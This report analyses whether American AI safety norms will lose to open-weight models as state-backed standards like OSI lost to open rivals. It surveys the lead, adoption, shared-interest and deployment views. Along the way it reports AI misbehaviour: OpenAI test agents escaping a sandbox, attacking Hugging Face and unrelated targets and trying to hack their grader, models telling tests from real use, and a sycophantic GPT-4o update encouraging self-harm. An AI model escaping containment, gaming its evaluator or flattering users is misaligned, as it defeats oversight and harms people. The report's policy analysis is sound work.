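# State-backed technology standards that lost to open ecosystems, and what they imply for AI safety norms

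## The question and its terms

Since the 1970s, several governments have tried to establish a technology by funding, buying or requiring it, but the rest of the world settled on a cheaper, more open rival. France's Minitel terminals, the OSI network standards and Japan's Fifth Generation computers are the best-known cases. Some people now ask whether the safety practices of the leading American AI companies will be displaced in the same way, because other developers, most of them Chinese, give away models that are only months behind the American ones.

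In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts openly shared models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safety filters on commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The wider problem, as Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, is that the American approach relies on developers controlling their models, and nobody controls a model that anyone can download.

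### Standards, ecosystems and diffusion

A standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, or lets people judge them by the same criteria. A4 paper is an everyday example. The AI Standards Hub, a British project on standards for AI, notes that the sides of an A4 sheet have a ratio of √2 to 1. Half a sheet therefore has the same shape as a whole one, and paper from any mill fits any printer. The international standards bodies define a standard more formally, in Electropedia (2013), as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical specifications, uses a looser definition. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) explains that a standard describes how to do something for those who choose to do it, and that the IETF neither mandates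 its use nor polices it.

In this report, a national standard is a standard or technology that a government funds, mandates or buys in order to establish it. The British three-pin plug is one, because the law requires most household appliances sold in Britain to come with it. Formal usage is narrower. The *US/TAG Glossary*, from the American trade association WMIA, limits the term to standards that a national standards body has adopted and published. That would exclude Minitel, which was a product, and the Fifth Generation project, which was a research programme.

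An ecosystem is a technology together with the users, suppliers, tools and skills that have grown up around it. A games console's ecosystem includes its players, the studios that write games for it, the programmers who know its quirks, and the shops that sell second-hand cartridges.

Ecosystems grow largely through network effects, the gains each user gets when more people use the same or a compatible system. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) is the classic statement of the idea in economics and uses the telephone as an example, but the observation is older. In 1908 the president of the American telephone company AT&T called a telephone with nobody at the other end "one of the most useless things in the world" (quoted in Romero, 2018, *Network Effects*). The effect is direct for telephones and indirect for game consoles, where more players attract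 more games, which in turn attract more players. Once a system is far enough ahead, users may find it too expensive or difficult to leave, which economists call lock-in.

The strength of network effects has to be measured case by case. Robert Metcalfe, the main inventor of the Ethernet office network, sold it in the 1980s by claiming that its value rose with the square of the number of connected users. The formula comes from counting the possible pairs of users, which number 45 among ten users and 190 among twenty. But Romero finds little evidence for it, and network effects did not stop email from displacing the fax machine or Facebook from displacing MySpace.

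Diffusion is the spread of a capability to users and makers beyond those who first had it. For example, the American armed forces built satellite navigation for their own use, and it is now in nearly every phone.

### Three meanings of "open"

People use "open" in these debates for three different things, and a technology can be open in one respect and shut in another.

Sometimes "open" refers to how a standard is written. Under American and European procurement rules, a standard is open when any interested party may take part in writing it. Mark Nottingham, a veteran author of internet standards, explained this definition for APNIC (2024), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. In practice, he notes, effective participation takes expertise, time and frequent travel, and a small group of specialists often ends up dominating the work on each subject.

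The British government uses "open" mainly to mean that anyone may copy, distribute and use a standard free or at low cost. A standard that anyone may read and implement on those terms is an open specification. But neither the IETF nor the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the web's standards, normally lets outsiders publish altered versions of its texts.

In AI, an "open" model is usually an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up most of the model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls.

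Open weights fall well short of open source. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative (unrelated to the OSI network standards), requires the parameters, the code used to prepare the data and train the system, all the training data the developer may legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who checked models against the definition passed a handful, including Pythia and OLMo, and failed Meta's Llama 2. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the recipe for its training data.

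An internet standard and an open-weight model are open in nearly opposite ways. Outsiders can argue over an IETF draft but may not publish a modified version of the finished standard. They have no say in how a company trains an open-weight model, but they can modify it as they like once it is released. The freedom to modify is the one that matters for safety, because it includes removing the developer's protections.

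### The three national projects

Minitel was a service of the French state telephone administration that, from the early 1980s, lent subscribers free terminals for looking up numbers, booking trains and exchanging messages. Governments in Europe, North America and Asia backed OSI (Open Systems Interconnection), a family of international standards for connecting computers of every make. The Fifth Generation project was a ten-year programme, begun in 1982, in which Japan's trade ministry paid to develop a new kind of computer for AI that would work by logical inference.

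OSI also shows why "open" needs separate meanings for who can help draft a standard and how freely people can use it. Any interested party could join OSI's drafting, but manufacturers had to buy the standards on paper, one copy at a time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*. OSI lost to the internet's TCP/IP protocols, which were developed by a small community of contractors to the US Defense Department's research agency and which anyone could implement for free.

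### What AI developers do for safety

A safety practice is something a developer or an authority does to reduce harm. The leading AI companies have six main ones.

- Refusal training: after a model has learnt to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples until it declines certain requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon.
- Filtering the training data: the developer takes out dangerous material, on engineering viruses for instance, before training starts, so that the model has less chance to learn it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe one filter that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run but threw out many harmless documents too.
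- Monitoring use: automatic classifiers scan what users send and what the model returns, and block what looks dangerous. The developer can also search its records for patterns of misuse and close accounts.
- Restricting access: the developer keeps the weights to itself, checks who its customers are and reserves some abilities for approved users. OpenAI runs a programme of this sort for people who defend computer systems, and admitted Hugging Face to it after the break-in. Control of access also lets a developer take a model back. In April 2025, as Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI returned its GPT-4o model to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm.
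- Testing before release: the developer or an outside evaluator tries to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, sometimes with the other protections switched off so as to see the worst case. OpenAI was running a test of this kind when its models got out.
- Published thresholds and reports: a company announces in advance how capable a model must be before it adds protections or holds the model back. With each release it publishes a model card, a document on what the model can do, how the company tested it and which risks remain.

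Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also warn that the tests are becoming less reliable because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

A safeguard is a safety practice that uses technical means to limit what a model will do or who may use it, such as refusal training or usage filters. Publishing a model card is a safety practice but not a safeguard. A safety norm is a safety practice that others expect a developer to follow, whether or not a law requires it. Published thresholds have come closest to that status. Companies committed to them at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and they have since become a mainstream sign of responsible conduct, according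 to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated documents setting out such thresholds. Most of this remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of it into law.

None of the six is a standard in the way OSI was. Computers that follow different network standards cannot exchange data, but a model works with other software equally well whether or not its developer tested it for safety. Safety practices fit the other half of the definition better, the part about judging products alike. A shared test of whether a model helps people make pathogens would be a standard in that sense. American safety practices also began largely as company policies, while a government purchasing mandate backed OSI. Both differences make the historical cases weaker evidence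 about AI safety norms.

### Who leads in December 2026

American companies make the most capable publicly available models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December 2026, with a score of 368. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first.

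The best open-weight model on the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and scored 337. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. Chinese developers also supply most of the open-weight models in heavy use. By Mozilla's count, they built seven of the ten models with the most traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in August. American companies also make open-weight models, including Amazon, which released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and OpenAI.

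The frontier lead is the time by which the most capable models lead the best models available elsewhere. Raschka measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. By this measure, on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The real lead may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

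### Four views and five disputed points

Two of the four main views tie safety norms to national strength, and in both, norms spread with technology. In the first view, American safety practices will fade as OSI did, because users will move to cheaper open-weight models and leave the practices behind with the closed services. In the second, the United States should keep its frontier lead and get its models into wide use abroad so that its practices spread with them.

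The other two views do not depend on who leads. One is that countries will adopt safety practices because they face the same dangers, whoever built the best model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, and *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that a country's ability to evaluate models matters more than where they were built. The last view is that the deciding factor is how a model reaches its users. Developers, whether American or Chinese, cannot control a model once its weights are public, so protection has to come from what training left out of the model and from the systems and institutions around it. Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model".

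The four views part on five points, and evidence bears on each of them.

- Why the national projects lost. If state backing was itself the cause, their history has little bearing on practices that private companies devised. If price and ease of use were the cause, it bears on them directly, because open-weight models have both advantages.
- Whether security rules outlived the projects. Rules that one country made, and that stayed in force after its technology had lost, would count heavily against the idea that norms go down with their makers.
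- Whether AI is that kind of contest. The OSI and TCP/IP protocols were incompatible, so a network had to choose or pay to bridge the two. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey use open and closed models side by side.
- Which AI practices survive the release of weights. A filter that runs on the developer's servers is gone as soon as users run the model on their own machines. Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder to put back.
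- What carries practices abroad. The candidates include law, trade, shared research and the shock of an accident, and only some of them need a country with a lead.

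## Two views that tie safety norms to national strength

Two strategies might keep American AI safety practices from fading as OSI did. One is to keep American models well ahead of all others, so that the rest of the world follows the companies with the strictest practices. The other is to get American models into use everywhere, if necessary by giving them away. Many people want both, including Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. But the two aims conflict over open-weight models, which spread easily because nobody controls them.

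### Keep the lead

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made the fullest case for the lead. It depends on four claims: safety takes time, a lead buys that time, a developer can protect people only from a model it controls, and other companies copy the leader.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building the next generation of AI. He believes this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of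 billions of dollars in damage.

By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He does not want companies to stop training models. He thought the first calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

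His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
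2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argues democracies acting without China can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, the Chinese projects could pass them. Amodei expects those projects to run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and to give China military dominance if they succeed.

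On this argument, developers can take extra time only while their lead lasts. The best closed models are three to four months ahead of the best open-weight models, which might allow a longer round of testing before each release, but not the year or two that Amodei wants.

Anthropic had already proposed a way to enlarge the budget in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. The paper argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly through control over chips. China cannot make enough advanced chips. By one estimate the paper cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic therefore wants the government to stop chip smuggling and close the legal gap that lets Chinese companies use American chips in data centres abroad. It also wants action against distillation, or training a model on the outputs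 of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

The paper also says that if Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release new models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence of weaker practice in China, Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This is evidence of a gap in what the labs disclose, but not that competition caused it, since the American labs were in the same race and published more.

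Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the idea of a budget but thinks Amodei's side measures it in the wrong unit. He gives less weight to America's research lead of a few months than to its computing power, which is about nine times China's. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Because parallel experiments partly duplicate one another, he estimates that this makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, the American lab could match its rival's research effort with under a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

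Parrack also doubts that pacing causes much delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. But he warns that any lead is illusory if China can erase it overnight by distilling American models or stealing their weights, and he does not think the American labs are on course to protect themselves against a determined state. He would use some of the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

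#### Control of the model

A lead gives a developer time to find a model's faults, but the developer can act on faults found after release only if it still controls the model. Amodei made this argument in Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026 on open-weight models. He wrote that open-weight models, wherever they come from, potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. A company with a closed model can do all three. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored an earlier version.

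Despite this, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models. Some American officials were reportedly considering barring American businesses from using Chinese ones. He argues that legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan cyberattacks or biological attacks, so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without reducing the danger. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He worries most about a Chinese model that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services, which a ban on business use would not prevent.

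He also asks for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He concedes that the tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because it is in China's interest too, so this part of his programme depends on a shared danger as much as on an American lead.

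#### Do followers copy the leader?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the spread of good practice from one company to another a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented staff, which puts pressure on competitors. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that a company doesn't have to be ahead for this to work, but that the leading company can do more to raise the others' standards.

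This is the weakest of the four claims, because followers copy the leader's speed as well as its caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race too. He thinks the example doesn't justify the racing, because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate and believes a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

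The leader also has a commercial interest in the rules it proposes. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

Copying is even less reliable across borders. A recruit who chooses Anthropic over OpenAI can tell OpenAI why, but Chinese labs hire largely from a different pool of people and answer to a different government. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei wants to slow China down by restricting its chips while saying that pacing will eventually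 need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

For American companies, Amodei replies by pointing to Anthropic, which he says has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to do what it thought right. He also notes that the White House, in an agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence, has recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not.

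With China, Anthropic relies more on bargaining power than on setting an example. *2028* argues that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead in capabilities, because the lead gives it influence. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that the United States needs leverage but thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He would threaten to restrict trade to obtain a deal that binds both sides. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that it is running out of time and prompt it to act while it still can. Amodei has some evidence that American companies copy one another, but his hopes for China are mostly a forecast.

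#### What this view predicts

If a lead gives labs time for safety work, their safety practices will probably weaken as the lead shrinks. Labs are likely to first drop the practices that delay a release, such as long tests and decisions to hold a model back. Refusal training and model cards take less time and will probably last longer. If Parrack is right that computing power is the real advantage, safety practices are likely to hold even with a lead of a few months, provided that export controls work and China cannot steal or distil what American labs build.

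The events of autumn 2026 don't fit the simple version of the prediction well. The lead was short by any public measure, yet OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. A run of accidents had just shown them the dangers of going too fast. One season is not conclusive, but it suggests that fear of an accident can outweigh fear of a competitor, at least for a while.

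### Win adoption

People who put adoption first argue that if enough of the world builds on one country's models, that country's choices about how models behave become normal. A developer's choices during training determine which requests a model refuses and how it describes events such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A school or ministry that builds a service on the model takes on those choices unless it retrains it. Switching becomes expensive as its staff learn the model's tools and local companies write software for it.

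Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominates AI worldwide, its models will carry the Communist Party's characteristics into other societies. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the United States must compete to "shape the global AI ecosystem" as well as to make the strongest models. Anthropic shares the concern, and in *2028* it lists global distribution as one of four fronts in the competition with China. But it ranks capability first because it expects the best models to win customers.

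Others doubt that the best models will win customers if they are closed. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the two ways to win in AI are to reach superintelligence first and to own the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead on the second, which gives it leverage over developing countries. In the worse of Anthropic's own two scenarios for 2028, China gains ground because its companies sell slightly less capable models that are cheap and "good enough", and that customers can run on their own premises. TCP/IP had a similar price advantage over OSI.

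#### The American government's position

The Trump administration adopted much of this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and therefore have geostrategic value. It calls for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values". It leaves each developer free to decide whether to release its weights, and proposes to help by making computing power easier for start-ups and universities to obtain. It also proposes that the government help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to allied countries, so that those countries do not turn to a rival.

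The plan does not treat open models mainly as a danger. It recognizes that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the provider of a closed model. Foreign customers have a further reason to hesitate over closed American models, because the American government can cut off their access, while nobody can cut off access to a model they have already downloaded. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals using its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

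#### The open letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and some officials began to consider restrictions on Chinese models. In response, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged Washington not to restrict open weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 organisations among the signatories. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and IT-Online also lists Palantir and IBM. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

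Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. Like them, he wants targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation. But he disputes their two claims about safety, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers.

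His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence could take years even in the best case. The signatories' claim is more plausible in computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In a related case, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in. Neither example settles the general question, and Amodei proposes testing each model before release.

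The companies in this dispute also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, so it gains when more people run their own. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted on 22 July that closed-model companies gain from closer scrutiny of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models at the time, yet OpenAI signed the letter within days.

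#### Hedlin's three proposals

The signatories asked the government to leave open weights alone, but Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants it to fund them. He accepts that open-weight models pose special dangers, but argues that if the United States withdrew, Chinese models would keep spreading and closed American models could not replace them. Open models are often cheaper, and companies and researchers like to modify them and keep their data on their own machines.

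He would therefore have the United States build safer open models, and he thinks it is well placed to do so because it leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. Its labs could look for ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models and add guardrails that users cannot easily strip out, then spread these methods through each new release. They could also share these methods with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

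Hedlin has three proposals for getting there. The government would promise in advance to pay for American open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety, paying only on delivery and taking no stake in the companies. Because investors hesitate to fund models that anyone can have for free, he thinks the sum would need to be tens of billions of dollars. Government agencies that benefit from running and adapting their own models would also give preference to secure American open-weight models when they buy. Finally, the closed-model companies would consider selling distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could legally train on the outputs of the best closed models. Amodei also addresses distillation, but his aim is to stop Chinese labs from doing it without permission.

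He also expects adoption to help diplomacy. If both countries make leading open-weight models, shared safety rules would burden them about equally. If the United States made none, China could see its proposed rules as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry, much as Beijing saw Amodei's plan.

#### Do norms travel with the model?

The weakest assumption in the adoption argument is that a model carries its maker's norms to its users. Open-weight models do this poorly because users can retrain them. Anthropic makes this point about Chinese models in *2028*: once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, including states and terrorists. The same is true of American open-weight models. American models could win most of the world's users without spreading American safety practices to the people most likely to cause harm.

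Hedlin replies that research can make safeguards harder to remove. Amodei allows for this too, pointing to work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which he thinks may make open-weight models safer. The methods both rely on are still in development.

The objection is strongest for deliberate misuse, but most people never retrain a model. A school that downloads one will normally use it as it comes, so the developer's choices about which requests to refuse, or how to respond to a suicidal teenager, reach the pupils. Adoption of a country's models can therefore spread its defaults among ordinary users, even if it does little to stop a determined attacker.

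Supporters of adoption also object to Amodei's plan. Leavy reads it as requiring someone to keep control of every new model and be able to withdraw it, which no open-weight developer can do. On that reading, rules for pacing would shut out American open models and leave the market for open models to Chinese developers. Anthropic's July statement is less restrictive, since it would allow the release of open models that tests show to be safe enough. Leavy's objection depends largely on whether the law would require developers to be able to withdraw a model or only to test it.

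#### What this view predicts

If adoption spreads norms, safety practices should follow market share. Where most developers build on Chinese open-weight models, local expectations about testing, disclosure and refusals should come to resemble those of Chinese labs. If those developers switch back to American open models, local expectations should shift back toward those of American labs. A longer American lead at the frontier should make little difference where few people use American models.

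The two views lead to different expectations about the situation at the end of 2026, when American companies make the most capable models and Chinese companies make most of the heavily used open-weight ones. If influence depends on capability, American practices should still be setting the example abroad, but if it depends on adoption, they should already be losing ground wherever Chinese models have become the usual choice.

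## Two views that do not depend on who leads

Safety practices could also take hold even if no one country sets the example, either because rival governments act on their own fears or because people and institutions protect themselves against models that nobody controls.

### Shared practice

Some people expect rival states to converge on AI safety out of self-interest. An AI system that escapes its operators' control is likely to first harm the country that runs it, and no government wants its citizens to be able to make a pathogen at home. The United States and China could therefore arrive at similar practices without trusting or imitating each other.

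Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make part of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that accidents caused by poorly regulated AI mainly harm the country with the weak rules, so governments have no obvious reason to compete by loosening regulation. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, where accidents had local effects and a backlash held the industry back in many countries. Narayanan and Kapoor limit this argument to accidents, since a government may care much less about a cyberattack on foreigners.

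#### Xi Jinping's speech

On 17 July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his most detailed public statement on AI so far. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also said that AI must be "secure and controllable" and urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

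Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, disagrees with observers who took the line about open source as a promise that Chinese companies would keep releasing weights whatever the risk. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he reads the speech as a version of Xi's 2014 statement that development and security depend on each other. China's regulation on generative AI likewise requires the state to give the two equal emphasis. The government knows that they can conflict and insists on having both. In Webster's view, it is embracing open models for now and has not decided how to balance development and security. He adds that the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before anyone had built a large language model of today's kind.

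Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reaches a similar conclusion in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026). He points out that a 2023 Chinese government initiative contained a very similar line about open source. Open models are China's biggest selling point abroad, so he would have expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to them. Xi also quoted an old saying about wise men adapting to change, which Sheehan takes as a hint that the policy could change with the technology.

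#### Why Beijing has not restricted open weights

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials found the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases have benefited China by putting its technology into use around the world and helping start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that have too few chips to both train new models and serve many users, and they undercut American companies' prices while Washington is restricting China's access to chips.

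Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to act out of fear that dissidents will use open models against the Communist Party, although foreign observers often expect this. Anyone who wants to reach many people on Chinese platforms has to pass several identity checks under close surveillance, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

He finds cyberattacks a more plausible trigger. American and British government testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. But China was already vulnerable to hostile states, and a criminal needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. The level of ability that would change officials' minds is therefore unclear. A disaster traced to a Chinese model could also bring recriminations like those China faced over Covid.

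A demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might also alarm the leadership. Even then, Webster notes, officials could order developers to filter their training data or strengthen refusals, and might decide that these steps made a ban on open releases unnecessary.

His last reason is that China is a fast follower. Chinese experts told him that if AI systems start to behave in dangerous and unexpected ways, American labs will probably see it first because their models are ahead. Beijing would then have time to block a release or copy an American remedy. China's relaxed position therefore depends partly on the American lead, and Beijing will have less warning as the gap closes.

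The closing gap appears to be making Chinese officials more careful. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted there that Xi was not previously known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

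CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in early July to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a possible compromise, a "tiered" system to balance the risks of open weights against their benefits. Arcesati cautions that the talk of restrictions may reflect worry about technology leaking abroad more than about dangerous models. An export rule adopted for that reason would still keep some dangerous models off the internet but would not make them safer to use inside China.

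#### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) bases a policy on this self-interest. He thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now, so he proposes that each country reduce the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". The most important decisions would be domestic, while talks between the two governments would help each side build AI more safely and see what precautions the other takes. He expects that without this information, leaders in both countries would assume the other side is racing ahead recklessly.

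The United States and China can teach each other different things. American researchers have more experience with technical work on frontier risks, such as testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators, while Chinese regulators have more experience with administering rules. They require developers to register and test models, oversee the labelling of AI-generated content, and have imposed strict rules on companion chatbots.

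Sheehan recognises that a test for a dangerous ability can show a rival how to build that ability. He suggests weighing the safety gains from each exchange against the capability gains. In his example, the United States should want even its adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

This plan excludes the bargaining that Anthropic and Salib have in mind, in which American leverage brings China to an agreement. Sheehan would walk away from any talks in which China offered safety measures in return for more chips. He argues that safety work needs a sustained wish to solve the problem, and that a government making a grudging concession would do it badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the same framework. Sheehan admits that working in parallel may not be enough if the technology moves quickly.

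#### Words and practice

Sceptics can point to evidence that Beijing means less by its speeches than foreign readers hope. Chinese officials have used "control" to mean state control over technology and the control of industrial machinery, as well as human control over AI. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI mainly covered the content that models produce. According to Lu, China still places only modest requirements on general-purpose models. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment judged in June 2025 that the government's immediate priority was economic growth, and that it backed China's new AI safety institute mostly to take part in global discussions.

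Defenders of this view can reply that it never depended on sincerity. There is also some evidence that words matter inside the Chinese system. Sheehan says officials and researchers use Xi's phrases to win regulatory fights and grants. Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety in China, found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety published each month rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. China's binding rules on registration and testing also show that the state enforces what it cares about.

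The reply is only partly convincing. Those rules grew out of the state's wish to control information, and papers and ministry meetings fall far short of a regulator holding back a model because it is dangerous. American self-interest has not produced a settled system either. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and that the process begun by a June 2026 executive order is still voluntary.

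If self-interest drives safety practice, Chinese precautions should tighten as Chinese models approach the frontier, whatever the size of the American lead. Practices that protect China, such as controls on agents in Chinese industry, should come well before those that mainly protect foreigners. A serious accident inside China should change its rules faster than any American example. This view would be less likely if Chinese companies kept releasing the weights of models as strong as the best American hacking models of spring 2026 without any new tests or mitigations.

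### Defence after release

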